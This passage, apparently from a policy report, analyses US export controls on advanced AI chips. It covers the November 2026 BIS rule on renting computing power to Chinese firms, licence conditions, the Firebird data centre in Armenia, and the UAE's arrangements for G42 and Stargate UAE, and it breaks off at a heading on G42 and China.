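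The threshold is stricter for newer chips because TPP counts the GB300's 4-bit speed. Measured at 8 bits, 200 GB300s equal about 500 H100s, so a customer renting GB300s reaches the limit with a third less 8-bit computing power than one renting H100s. TPP also measures speed rather than the amount of work done, so on its face the rule treats 800 H100s rented for a week as significant, but not 700 rented for a year.

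An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. How BIS treats several small customers in one building is less clear. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". An operator with three unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 300 H100s, therefore cannot be sure that the threshold applies to each one separately.

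Three other features make the control wider than it first appears:

- The exporter's "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, under the general definition in US export rules. Ignoring obvious signs is no defence.
- The control also covers later changes of use. If a data centre imports chips for local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original purchase.
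- The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Building a controlled chip into a foreign server does not free the server from the rule.

BIS decides on applications case by case, so a licence is possible. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, which could also train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

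Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. An operator that continues without one may "face future export restrictions". For a company that needs new chips every year or two, losing its supply could be worse than a fine.

**Chip designers.** The rule also affects countries that want to design their own AI chips. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced chips are upper-category data centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of the designer's ultimate parent can matter too. A start-up in Singapore may therefore find it harder to have its own chip made in Taiwan, even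 if it buys nothing from Nvidia.

The BIS rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, several of its licence exceptions and its control on model weights. The law therefore no longer requires a destination-based licence for France and most other countries outside the D groups, so exporters don't have to rely on BIS choosing not to enforce the requirement.

### Two disputes about the rule

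The press release from BIS (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, says only that BIS issued the rule at the direction of the other two. In practice this changes little for an applicant, because the rule names BIS as the responsible agency and lists BIS officials as contacts. It could matter where the text is unclear, if the officials who answer questions about a clause did not write it.

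The more serious disagreement is about data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these deployments. If the deployments were unlawful, operators and their suppliers could face penalties for business they thought was permitted.

The operators' best evidence is BIS's earlier position that renting out computing power is not an export. Wiley concludes from this that US export controls did not bar the practice before the new rule. But BIS has required a licence since 2023 for chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent, and it describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". If a supplier sent chips to a site in Malaysia that a single Chinese customer had reserved in full before the chips arrived, an enforcement lawyer could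 argue that they had been "for" the Chinese company from the start. The argument looks weak for ordinary cloud rental, where the operator bought chips first and found customers later. BIS's word "extension" makes it weaker, because it implies that the older controls did not go that far.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". His description fits a practice that was legal before the rule at least as well as one that was illegal.

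### Three shipments

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has ten GB300 racks to sell in December 2026, and three customers are interested. The racks contain 720 GPUs with a total of 43.2 million TPP, and the upper category clearly covers them.

**A sale to a Malaysian cloud company** requires a licence because of the destination alone. Before 19 November it would not have needed one in practice, because Malaysia was not in a D group and BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The exclusion requires a US parent, so a Malaysian-owned company does not qualify. The server maker should apply to BIS and expect questions about the company's owners and customers. If the company plans to rent more than 200 of the 720 GPUs to Chinese firms, the sale needs a licence for that reason too, and the application should say so. If the company's ultimate parent turns out to be Chinese, BIS will probably refuse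 the licence.

**An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia.** The chips are going to the same country, but the exclusion for US-owned recipients applies, so the server maker can ship without a licence as long as the required reports are filed. The exclusion removes only the licence requirement based on destination. If the server maker knows that the American company will rent more than 200 of the GPUs to a Chinese AI developer, it still needs a licence for the data centre's use of the chips, just as it would for a Malaysian buyer. If the American company takes on that customer a year later, the American company must get the licence.

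Shipping to **a French firm** requires no licence based on destination, because France is in A:5 and in none of the D groups. If the firm's ultimate parent is French and no party to the sale is on the Entity List, the server maker can ship the racks once it has checked who will use them. The French firm may then rent up to 200 of the GPUs to Chinese companies without a licence. When it replaces the racks, it can sell them without a licence to another French company for that company's own use. Selling them to a buyer in Dubai is a re-export to a D:4 country, so the French firm would have to apply to BIS even though it has never done business in the United States.

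## Setting the terms between governments

A government that can refuse an export licence can also ask for something in return for granting it. The United States has attached conditions to some chip exports and considered attaching others. Most of these conditions are versions of the eight terms below.

| Term | Purpose | How a breach would show | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the supplier's country | Adds computing capacity at home as well as abroad | Promised projects do not start, or spending falls behind | Release chips in step with money spent |
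| Capacity reserved for the supplier's companies | Leaves much of the computing with firms the supplier can regulate | Those companies complain, or ownership records show a shortfall | Hold back the local buyer's share |
| Physical and cyber security | Protects chips and AI models from theft | Inspectors find a weakness, or thieves use it | Stop shipments until the operator fixes it |
| Limits on Chinese equipment and customers | Keeps China from spying on the site or renting its chips | Equipment turns up on a site visit, customers in billing records | Order removal, or suspend the licence |
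| Reporting and inspection | Lets the supplier check the other terms | A report is late, or inspectors count fewer chips than it lists | Investigate the missing chips and refuse new ones |
| Export controls like the supplier's | Makes onward sale a crime in the buyer's country too | The country passes no law, or never enforces it | Require more licences for the whole country |
| Expiry date | Forces a new review | Shipping records are later than the permission | Fine the exporter |
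| Payment to the state | Raises revenue from the sale | Customs records show unpaid duty | Hold the goods |

Nearly all of these terms rely on the same few penalties. BIS can suspend a licence, refuse the next one, fine the exporter or put the buyer on the Entity List, but it cannot take back chips already running abroad. Threatening to cut off future chips works best when a buyer is halfway through a building programme, and hardly works once the buyer has all the chips it wants. A supplier that cares about its terms should therefore deliver in instalments.

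### How the terms work in practice

Investment pledges are hard to enforce. The Emirati agreement of May 2025 includes a pledge to match investment in the United States. Unless such a pledge sets a ratio and a date, nobody can tell when the buyer has broken it, and a wealthy state fund can count purchases toward it that it was going to make anyway.

If a buyer fails to provide reserved capacity, the companies that lose out will notice quickly. Defining the reserved share is harder than detecting a breach. "Half for American companies" could mean that an American cloud company owns half the chips in a data centre and rents most of them to local customers, or that it owns none and rents all the chips it uses.

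The fullest public list of US security demands comes from the 2024 programme for approving data centres in advance. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* mentions limits on who may enter the building or use the network, a cybersecurity plan, a logging and monitoring plan, and a supply chain plan that keeps out prohibited vendors. An inspector can check most of this in a visit. But a careful theft of an AI model may leave no trace, so a clean record is only weak evidence of good security.

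Chinese customers are harder to detect than Chinese equipment, because a Chinese developer can rent computing power through a front company in a third country. Part of this term has been law since November 2026, so BIS can act against an operator that exceeds the 12 million TPP threshold without a licence, even if no agreement mentions customers.

The United States benefits when another country adopts matching export controls, because local police can search a dealer's warehouse and American officials usually cannot. But a government can pass such a law to please Washington and then ignore it, so prosecutions are better evidence of enforcement than the statute.

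A licence that expires on a fixed date can be unfair to the buyer if BIS has no deadline of its own, because the buyer then bears all the losses from delay. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2026 that the United States should define the time between approval and delivery, because chips are at their peak only briefly before the next generation arrives.

Payments to the state have mostly concerned China. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of chips, including Nvidia's H200. The law firm Pillsbury connects the tariff with a rule on chip exports from the same month.

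### Memorandum, licence or listing

A memorandum between governments, such as the US-Saudi AI partnership of November 2025, records what both sides intend but does not normally permit any shipment. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced their agreement in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not approve chips for G42 until six months later. If one side breaks a memorandum, the other can protest or withhold licences it has not yet granted.

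An individual licence covers a particular exporter, buyer, product and quantity. Its conditions are binding, and BIS can change, suspend or revoke it without notice. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the public learns only what the parties or the government choose to announce.

The most generous arrangement for a buyer is to be listed by name in the rules as an approved entity. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department announced that the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE no longer needed licences for AI chips and servers (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). A licence lets BIS set a maximum, such as the 35,000 GB300s it had allowed G42. Once a company no longer needs a licence, that maximum doesn't apply, and any limit has to come from the rule or from another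 agreement.

A listing is at least public. In one sentence of the same rule, BIS promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on the Commerce Secretary to testify. She might never have learned of the same favour if BIS had granted it through a series of individual licences.

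### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

The remaining legal form is advance approval of a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) programme in October 2024 for countries to which advanced chip exports need a licence, except those in Country Group D:5. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* states the aim as "quick and reliable" exports to trusted users.

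The process in 2024 had four steps:

1. The operator applied with its security plans, a list of current and potential customers, and an account of its dealings with sanctioned parties.
2. Its government gave the required assurances to the Commerce and State Departments.
3. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided on the application. They could consider the country's export controls and whether the operator agreed to on-site checks.
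4. An approved operator received a letter listing the permitted items and its conditions. It then had to report every six months on the chips it held, how it was using them, and who its customers were.

Export Compliance Daily notes that an approved operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a rejected applicant can still receive chips under ordinary licences.

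The Diffusion Rule split the programme into universal and national status and added conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an American company with universal status could install no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States. Approved companies also needed permission to train certain powerful models outside the partner countries, but they could fine-tune such a model (adjust it with further training) if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

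Few of these additions can have had much effect, because BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule eight months before the main security duties were due to begin. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still showed the guidelines for national and universal status in August 2026, but the November 2026 rule amended Part 748, which contains the programme, so the 2025 additions are probably gone. Even if they remain, the training limit cannot work, because it refers to a control on model weights that BIS has abolished.

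The original 2024 programme is probably still in force, but there is little public evidence that it has been used. Nixon Peabody (2024), a law firm, noted that BIS had not publicly named any approved data centre when the programme began, and G42, Humain and the Armenian project described below all received individual licences instead. Only users listed in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 may receive goods under the programme, so exporters can check there whether a particular buyer is eligible.

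The Bureau of Industry and Security can also take a name off the list. Its End-User Review Committee removed Chinese factories of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older, general version of the programme. An operator that plans a data centre around this status should have a contract that remains in force if it loses the status.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program promotes chips as part of a package with cloud services, AI models and applications. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, according to the law firm Steptoe. The department invited proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

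The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asked groups of companies to cover five layers: hardware and cloud infrastructure, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. The lead company in each group had to be American. Companies from "countries of concern" and firms they controlled could not join. Each group needed a target market but did not need to have a buyer yet.

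For hardware, the department presumed that a package had enough US content if at least 51 percent of its value was American. The value of manufacturing in the United States counts toward that share. TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, so some packages built around them may fall below 51 percent, though this does not automatically disqualify a proposal.

The call also allowed for national AI champions. In exceptional cases, a foreign company could supply the largest part of the hardware, or the AI models, but only in its home country and only if the Commerce Secretary decided that this served American interests. Humain, for example, could in principle do this in a package for Saudi Arabia but not in one for Egypt.

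Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups for the programme, by then renamed American SI Exports. Several companies lead more than one group, so IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM. A second route, for single deals, opened on 30 November. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) explains that applicants on this route do not have to offer every layer.

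The 33 packages are offers for foreign buyers to choose from, and neither IANS nor Stan reports that a foreign government has bought one. Selection brings introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal financing, but the International Trade Administration does not guarantee a licence or financing. The faster review is probably the most useful of these benefits to a foreign buyer of chips.

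Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The selection criteria only partly address this concern. The call favours markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, but it lets the department choose packages for any foreign market. With Microsoft and IBM among the leaders, some of the eventual sales would surely have happened without help. A fair test of the programme would be to count the buyers who turned down a serious Chinese offer.

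### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered making some of these terms a general rule, and in late February it sent a draft to other agencies. The draft would have required companies to get US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, including those to allies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

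The conditions grew with the size of the order. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, gives these thresholds:

- Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have had a fairly simple review, with some exemptions. That many chips equal about 2,500 H100s and need about 2 megawatts.
- If one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have had to take part in the approval. The United States would have allowed such exports only to allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. The draft did not set a ratio.

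At the prices used earlier, 200,000 GB300s would cost $7.6–9.8 billion and need about 420 megawatts. The 35,000 chips authorised for G42 were far below that level, so the investment condition would have applied only to the largest projects. A government could also have avoided the condition by splitting 300,000 chips between two national champions, because the threshold applied to each company separately.

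The Diffusion Rule had instead let a capped country double its allowance from about 50,000 H100s to 100,000 by reaching an agreement with Washington, and it never required investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reports that the official notice gave no reason, and an administration official told Bloomberg that discussions had been preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal to opposition from the American AI industry, which is plausible because the draft would have added paperwork to sales in friendly countries. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 focuses on Chinese customers and the risk of diversion. The United States can still negotiate investment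 country by country.

### Firebird in Armenia

A small country can obtain a large supply of chips by hosting an American company's data centre, as Armenia is doing. Firebird, an American cloud company, is building one near the town of Hrazdan with Nvidia chips and Dell servers. Firebird still needed a licence, because the exclusion for US-owned recipients covers only the five countries BIS named in November 2026.

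Nvidia announced the Armenian AI project in June 2025. *Armenian Prime Minister thanks Trump for greenlighting Nvidia exports for major project*, published by Armenpress, reported that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan raised it with President Trump. Firebird (2025) announced its first US export authorisation on 20 November, with an initial investment of $500 million. On 9 February 2026, during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan, the company announced a second licence for another 41,000 GB300s. Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* put the whole project at $4 billion and 50,000 GPUs.

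The second licence alone is larger than the limit for G42 or Humain in November 2025:

- 41,000 × 2.53 = about 104,000 H100-equivalents
- 41,000 × 2.12 kilowatts = 87 megawatts
- 41,000 × $38,000–49,000 = $1.6–2.0 billion for the chips

Early reports described a 100-megawatt data centre with a first phase costing $500 million. The 100 megawatts must describe the finished site, whose full 50,000 GPUs would need about 106 megawatts. Even if Firebird had spent the entire $500 million on GB300s, it could have bought at most 13,000, which need less than 30 megawatts.

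*Armenia as a Global AI Hub* (2026), from the country's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, predicts that the project will put Armenia among the world's top five. That looks doubtful, because several companies are building on the scale of one gigawatt, which the Middle East Institute estimates takes roughly 500,000 chips, ten times Firebird's planned total.

The site opened in summer 2026, close to the original schedule. The Next Web reports that Pashinyan, a Kazakh deputy prime minister and the senior American diplomat in Armenia attended, and considers the site's location inside Russia's traditional sphere of influence significant. Some chips from the first phase are presumably installed. In June the ministry still said the 41,000 chips would be added later, so they count only as authorised until someone reports a delivery.

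Little is known about what Firebird or Armenia promised in return. The announced money is going into Armenia, and there is no public pledge to invest in the United States. Firebird's chief executive, Razmig Hovaghimian, told Bloomberg that the company had "figured out the [export] standards" and could apply them in other markets, according to OC Media. This suggests detailed security conditions, but he did not list them.

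### Unpublished terms

The conditions of Firebird's licences and the security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain are unpublished. Outsiders cannot check whether these licences limit Chinese customers, reserve capacity for American companies, allow surprise inspections or expire on a certain date. They also cannot tell whether a buyer has complied. BIS could have warned a company or delayed its chips without outsiders knowing.

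The Middle East Institute wants the Gulf requirements published so that chipmakers and data centre operators know what to build for. The fair objection to publishing a secure network's layout or the details of its guards does not apply to quantities, delivery dates or limits on customers.

The United States has already published terms of this kind for China. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States, and requires recipients to screen customers who might use the chips remotely. A company in Riyadh that hopes to follow Humain has no such published terms and has to guess at the main conditions on its purchases.

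## The United Arab Emirates: dividing chips between G42 and American companies

The United Arab Emirates has obtained chips under all three legal forms: individual licences for Microsoft and G42, an agreement between governments in May 2025, and since July 2026 a list of companies that need no licence. The main Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Its subsidiary Khazna builds data centres.

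### The promise of May 2025

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and several American companies would help operate it, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The statement says the computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". The governments also promised to improve operators' checks on their customers.

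The chip numbers come from anonymous sources who described a draft to Bloomberg and Reuters that week. Fortune (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report, put the quota at 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027 and said the terms could still change. In *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, Freifeld wrote for Reuters that the arrangement might run until 2030. The draft gave G42 20 percent of the chips and split the rest among American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

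If every chip were a GB300, the shares would be:

| | G42 (20%) | American companies (80%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per year | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| H100-equivalents per year | 253,000 | 1.01 million | 1.26 million |
| Power for one year's chips | 212 MW | 848 MW | 1.06 GW |
| Chips, 2025 to 2027 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Chips, 2025 to 2030 | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 3 million |

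Three years of chips under the quota would need about 3.2 gigawatts, and filling the whole 5-gigawatt campus would take almost five years. The campus can therefore be filled only if the quota runs to about 2030 or some of the chips come from outside it. A quota counted in chips also allows more computing power over time, because each generation is faster than the last. The Diffusion Rule's cap did not have this effect because BIS set it in total processing performance (TPP).

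Later articles sometimes treat the draft as final. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, from September 2026, describes a partnership "permitting" 500,000 chips a year. BIS's July 2026 rule cites the May 2025 framework but includes neither the quota nor the 20 percent share, so both are still best described as reported rather than confirmed.

Press reports also describe a stricter condition on investment in the United States than the official text does. GuruFocus' *Nvidia (NVDA) Set to Export 500,000 AI Chips Annually to UAE*, summarising Reuters, mentions a draft condition that G42 match each data centre it builds in the Emirates with another. The Commerce Department wrote only that G42 would lead a consortium investing in AI infrastructure in the Emirates and abroad, "including in the US". G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in November 2025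 that the company would "continue to match in the US" what it built at home, according to the radio station Hit 96.7. If the condition counts buildings, G42 could match a very large data centre with a small one, whereas a condition set in megawatts or dollars would be harder to satisfy cheaply.

G42's reported fifth of the chips is not necessarily for Emirati users. The reported split is based on who buys the chips, while the official statement covers who may use the computing power. G42 can satisfy both by buying chips and renting them to an American company. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* predicted that American customers would use and resell the computing power from G42's site.

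### Microsoft's licences, then G42's

Microsoft obtained licences before G42 did. It received the first ones in 2024, under the Biden administration, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. They let the company accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, as GB300s. Microsoft writes that both sets of licences came with strict technology safeguards.

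The unit makes these licences look larger than they are. At 0.32 H100-equivalents per A100:

- 21,500 × 0.32 = about 6,900 H100-equivalents
- 60,400 × 0.32 = about 19,000 H100-equivalents

The second approval amounts to roughly 7,500 GB300s measured by 8-bit speed, or 5,000 measured by TPP. Microsoft uses its chips in the Emirates to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

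Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters he thought direct access to the most advanced chips would be "part of G42's future". Soon afterwards, on 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s for G42.

The published licences of 2025 therefore cover about 42,500 GB300s, less than a tenth of the reported quota for one year. G42 was licensed for more than four-fifths of these chips and Microsoft for less than a fifth, roughly the reverse of the split in the draft. Other American companies may have received licences without announcing them, so the true split could be different, but no public evidence suggests that American companies had permission for anything close to 400,000 chips that year.

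### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS replaced this licence-by-licence approach with a final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule moved the country from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) to A:5, the group of close partners. BIS cited the country's own export controls and its military cooperation, including its role in an American operation against Iran.

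Unlike other A:5 countries, the Emirates still face a destination-based licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for every recipient not named on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under the STA exception? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
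| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | None |
| State-owned corporations, agencies' contractors and all other buyers | No | No | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is an exception that lets approved recipients obtain goods such as military items and satellites without individual licences. A data centre operator might use it to import thermal imaging cameras for its guards.

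The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies. A ministry can import GB300s without a licence, but a state-owned oil company cannot, even for the same work. BIS named only eight American companies, so others, such as Firebird, would need a licence or their own listing to build in Abu Dhabi.

The final recipient and all end users must be on the list, but the buyer of record and any intermediaries need not be. A dealer can therefore arrange a sale to Oracle without being listed. If the same dealer sells the servers to an Emirati bank, the sale needs a licence. A bank that only rents computing time from Core42 is probably not an end user, since it never receives the chips, but the rule does not say so directly.

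The list covers all subsidiaries of the eight American companies. For G42, BIS names only G42 Cloud Technology and Core42, so an exporter asked to ship servers to Khazna should check with BIS first.

MGX is an investment fund that Abu Dhabi set up for AI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), it aims to manage more than $100 billion and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Each export still needs a licence, but the promise of favourable review applies to any application "involving" MGX, which could include one for a data centre in which the fund is only one of several investors.

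A company that isn't on the list can apply to join it. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

The rule sets no maximum quantity for anyone on the list, so from July onwards G42 could legally have bought all 500,000 chips in the reported quota. Only an unpublished agreement or Nvidia's choice of customers can now limit G42 to the 20 percent share.

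Listing does not remove the licence requirements that depend on the use or the user. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) objected that the rule removed the limits on Chinese customers, which had been conditions of the licences G42 no longer needed. The objection was sound in August, but since November the worldwide control on renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies has filled part of the gap. G42 presumably has to comply with it like any other operator.

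The November rule may also have made it unclear whether exports of the stronger "a" chips to unlisted buyers need a licence. In July, BIS named the Emirates in the licence requirement for the weaker "b" chips. For the "a" chips, it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it abolished in November. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to require licences for the weaker chips but not the stronger ones. Still, an exporter with an unlisted customer in Dubai would need to check whether the November text names the Emirates.

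Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the move to A:5 also reduces some mandatory filings with CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. This helps the UAE, which has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

### Becoming a US company by April 2027

G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days. BIS explains that if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", they will have to apply again to stay on the list. Under a stricter note in the list, their approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 therefore needs a notice from BIS to keep its approval, even if it has become a U.S. company by then.

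The rule does not define a US company, and three meanings are possible:

- **Registration.** G42 could register a company in an American state within days. This would change very little, since the same people in Abu Dhabi would own and run it.
- **Headquarters.** BIS describes the eight American firms on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", and it uses the location of the headquarters or ultimate parent in its other rules on chips. This would require a real move of the company's management, or a new American parent.
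- **Ownership.** Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Leber and colleagues. G42 would have to sell a majority of its shares.

The reported promise and BIS's usual practice both suggest that registration alone would not be enough. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to The Next Web's account of the report, the options included an American majority shareholder or a new company set up in the United States, and G42 had not made a final decision. A G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions.

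A new American company could be the easier option if it took over only the business that buys and rents out chips, because Mubadala and Sheikh Tahnoon could then keep control of the rest of G42. But if Abu Dhabi owned most of the new company, its ultimate parent would still be Emirati, and BIS would have to decide whether to accept that.

A majority sale would also put the reported 20 percent Emirati share under American control, because American investors would own most of the company that buys those chips. American-controlled companies would then hold nearly all the chips on the campus. The Emirates would still have the buildings, the jobs and the power to regulate the site, but its government would not control a national champion.

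If G42 does not become an American company in time, it can still apply to stay on the list like any other Emirati company. Under the official timetable of 30 plus five days, it would need to apply by 2 March 2027, and preferably earlier, because BIS must also amend the list after that period. If G42 lost its place on the list, it would go back to individual licences. An expired approval would block new shipments, but it should not stop G42 from running chips it already has. G42 therefore has a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April.

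### Stargate UAE

The first project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data centre. G42 is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) reported that G42 pays for the buildings and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. Counting chips by owner would attribute this computing power to the Emirates, although an American company will use it.

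The date for the first 200 megawatts has moved twice. The partners first aimed for the end of 2026. In December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025). The same article reported more than 5,000 workers on the site. By June 2026 the target was again "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*.

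In early December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before normal use. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna was also preparing to hand over a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate, which brings the total for both sites to 300 megawatts.

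A finished building may not contain any chips yet. Epoch AI still put the Stargate site's computing power at zero on 18 November 2026, but its latest satellite image was a year old and could not have shown servers inside the buildings. Some chips had apparently reached Emirati companies before July, since Leber and colleagues refer to security conditions on "earlier shipments", but this does not show that any went to the Stargate site. Peng Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, but this was a plan rather than a count of chips delivered.

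The authorisation of November 2025 could not fill the two buildings by itself:

> 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.12 kilowatts = about 94,000 GB300s

G42's 35,000 chips would use 74 of the 200 megawatts, just over a third. (If the Commerce Department meant modules with two GPUs each, they would use about three-quarters.) The other 59,000 chips have to come under the July rule or unannounced licences. Epoch AI expects the full 200 megawatts to provide 253,000 H100-equivalents, as much as 100,000 GB300s, which is one year of G42's reported share.

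OpenAI and Oracle are on BIS's list with no end date. If G42's approval lapses before the racks are full, either company could buy the remaining chips, provided G42 supplied only the building. The April deadline therefore threatens G42's ownership of the chips more than it threatens the data centre.

Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. The government plans to replace the single campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites because of the threat from Iran (Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, citing Reuters). Stargate was to take 1 of the planned 5 gigawatts, and the other 4 have only been announced.

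The chips known to be working in the country amount to roughly 17,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of what the first two Stargate buildings should hold. They consist of the first 21,500 A100-equivalents that Microsoft had accumulated by late 2025 and more than 4,000 Blackwell chips that the CNAS index lists for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud.

### G42 and China

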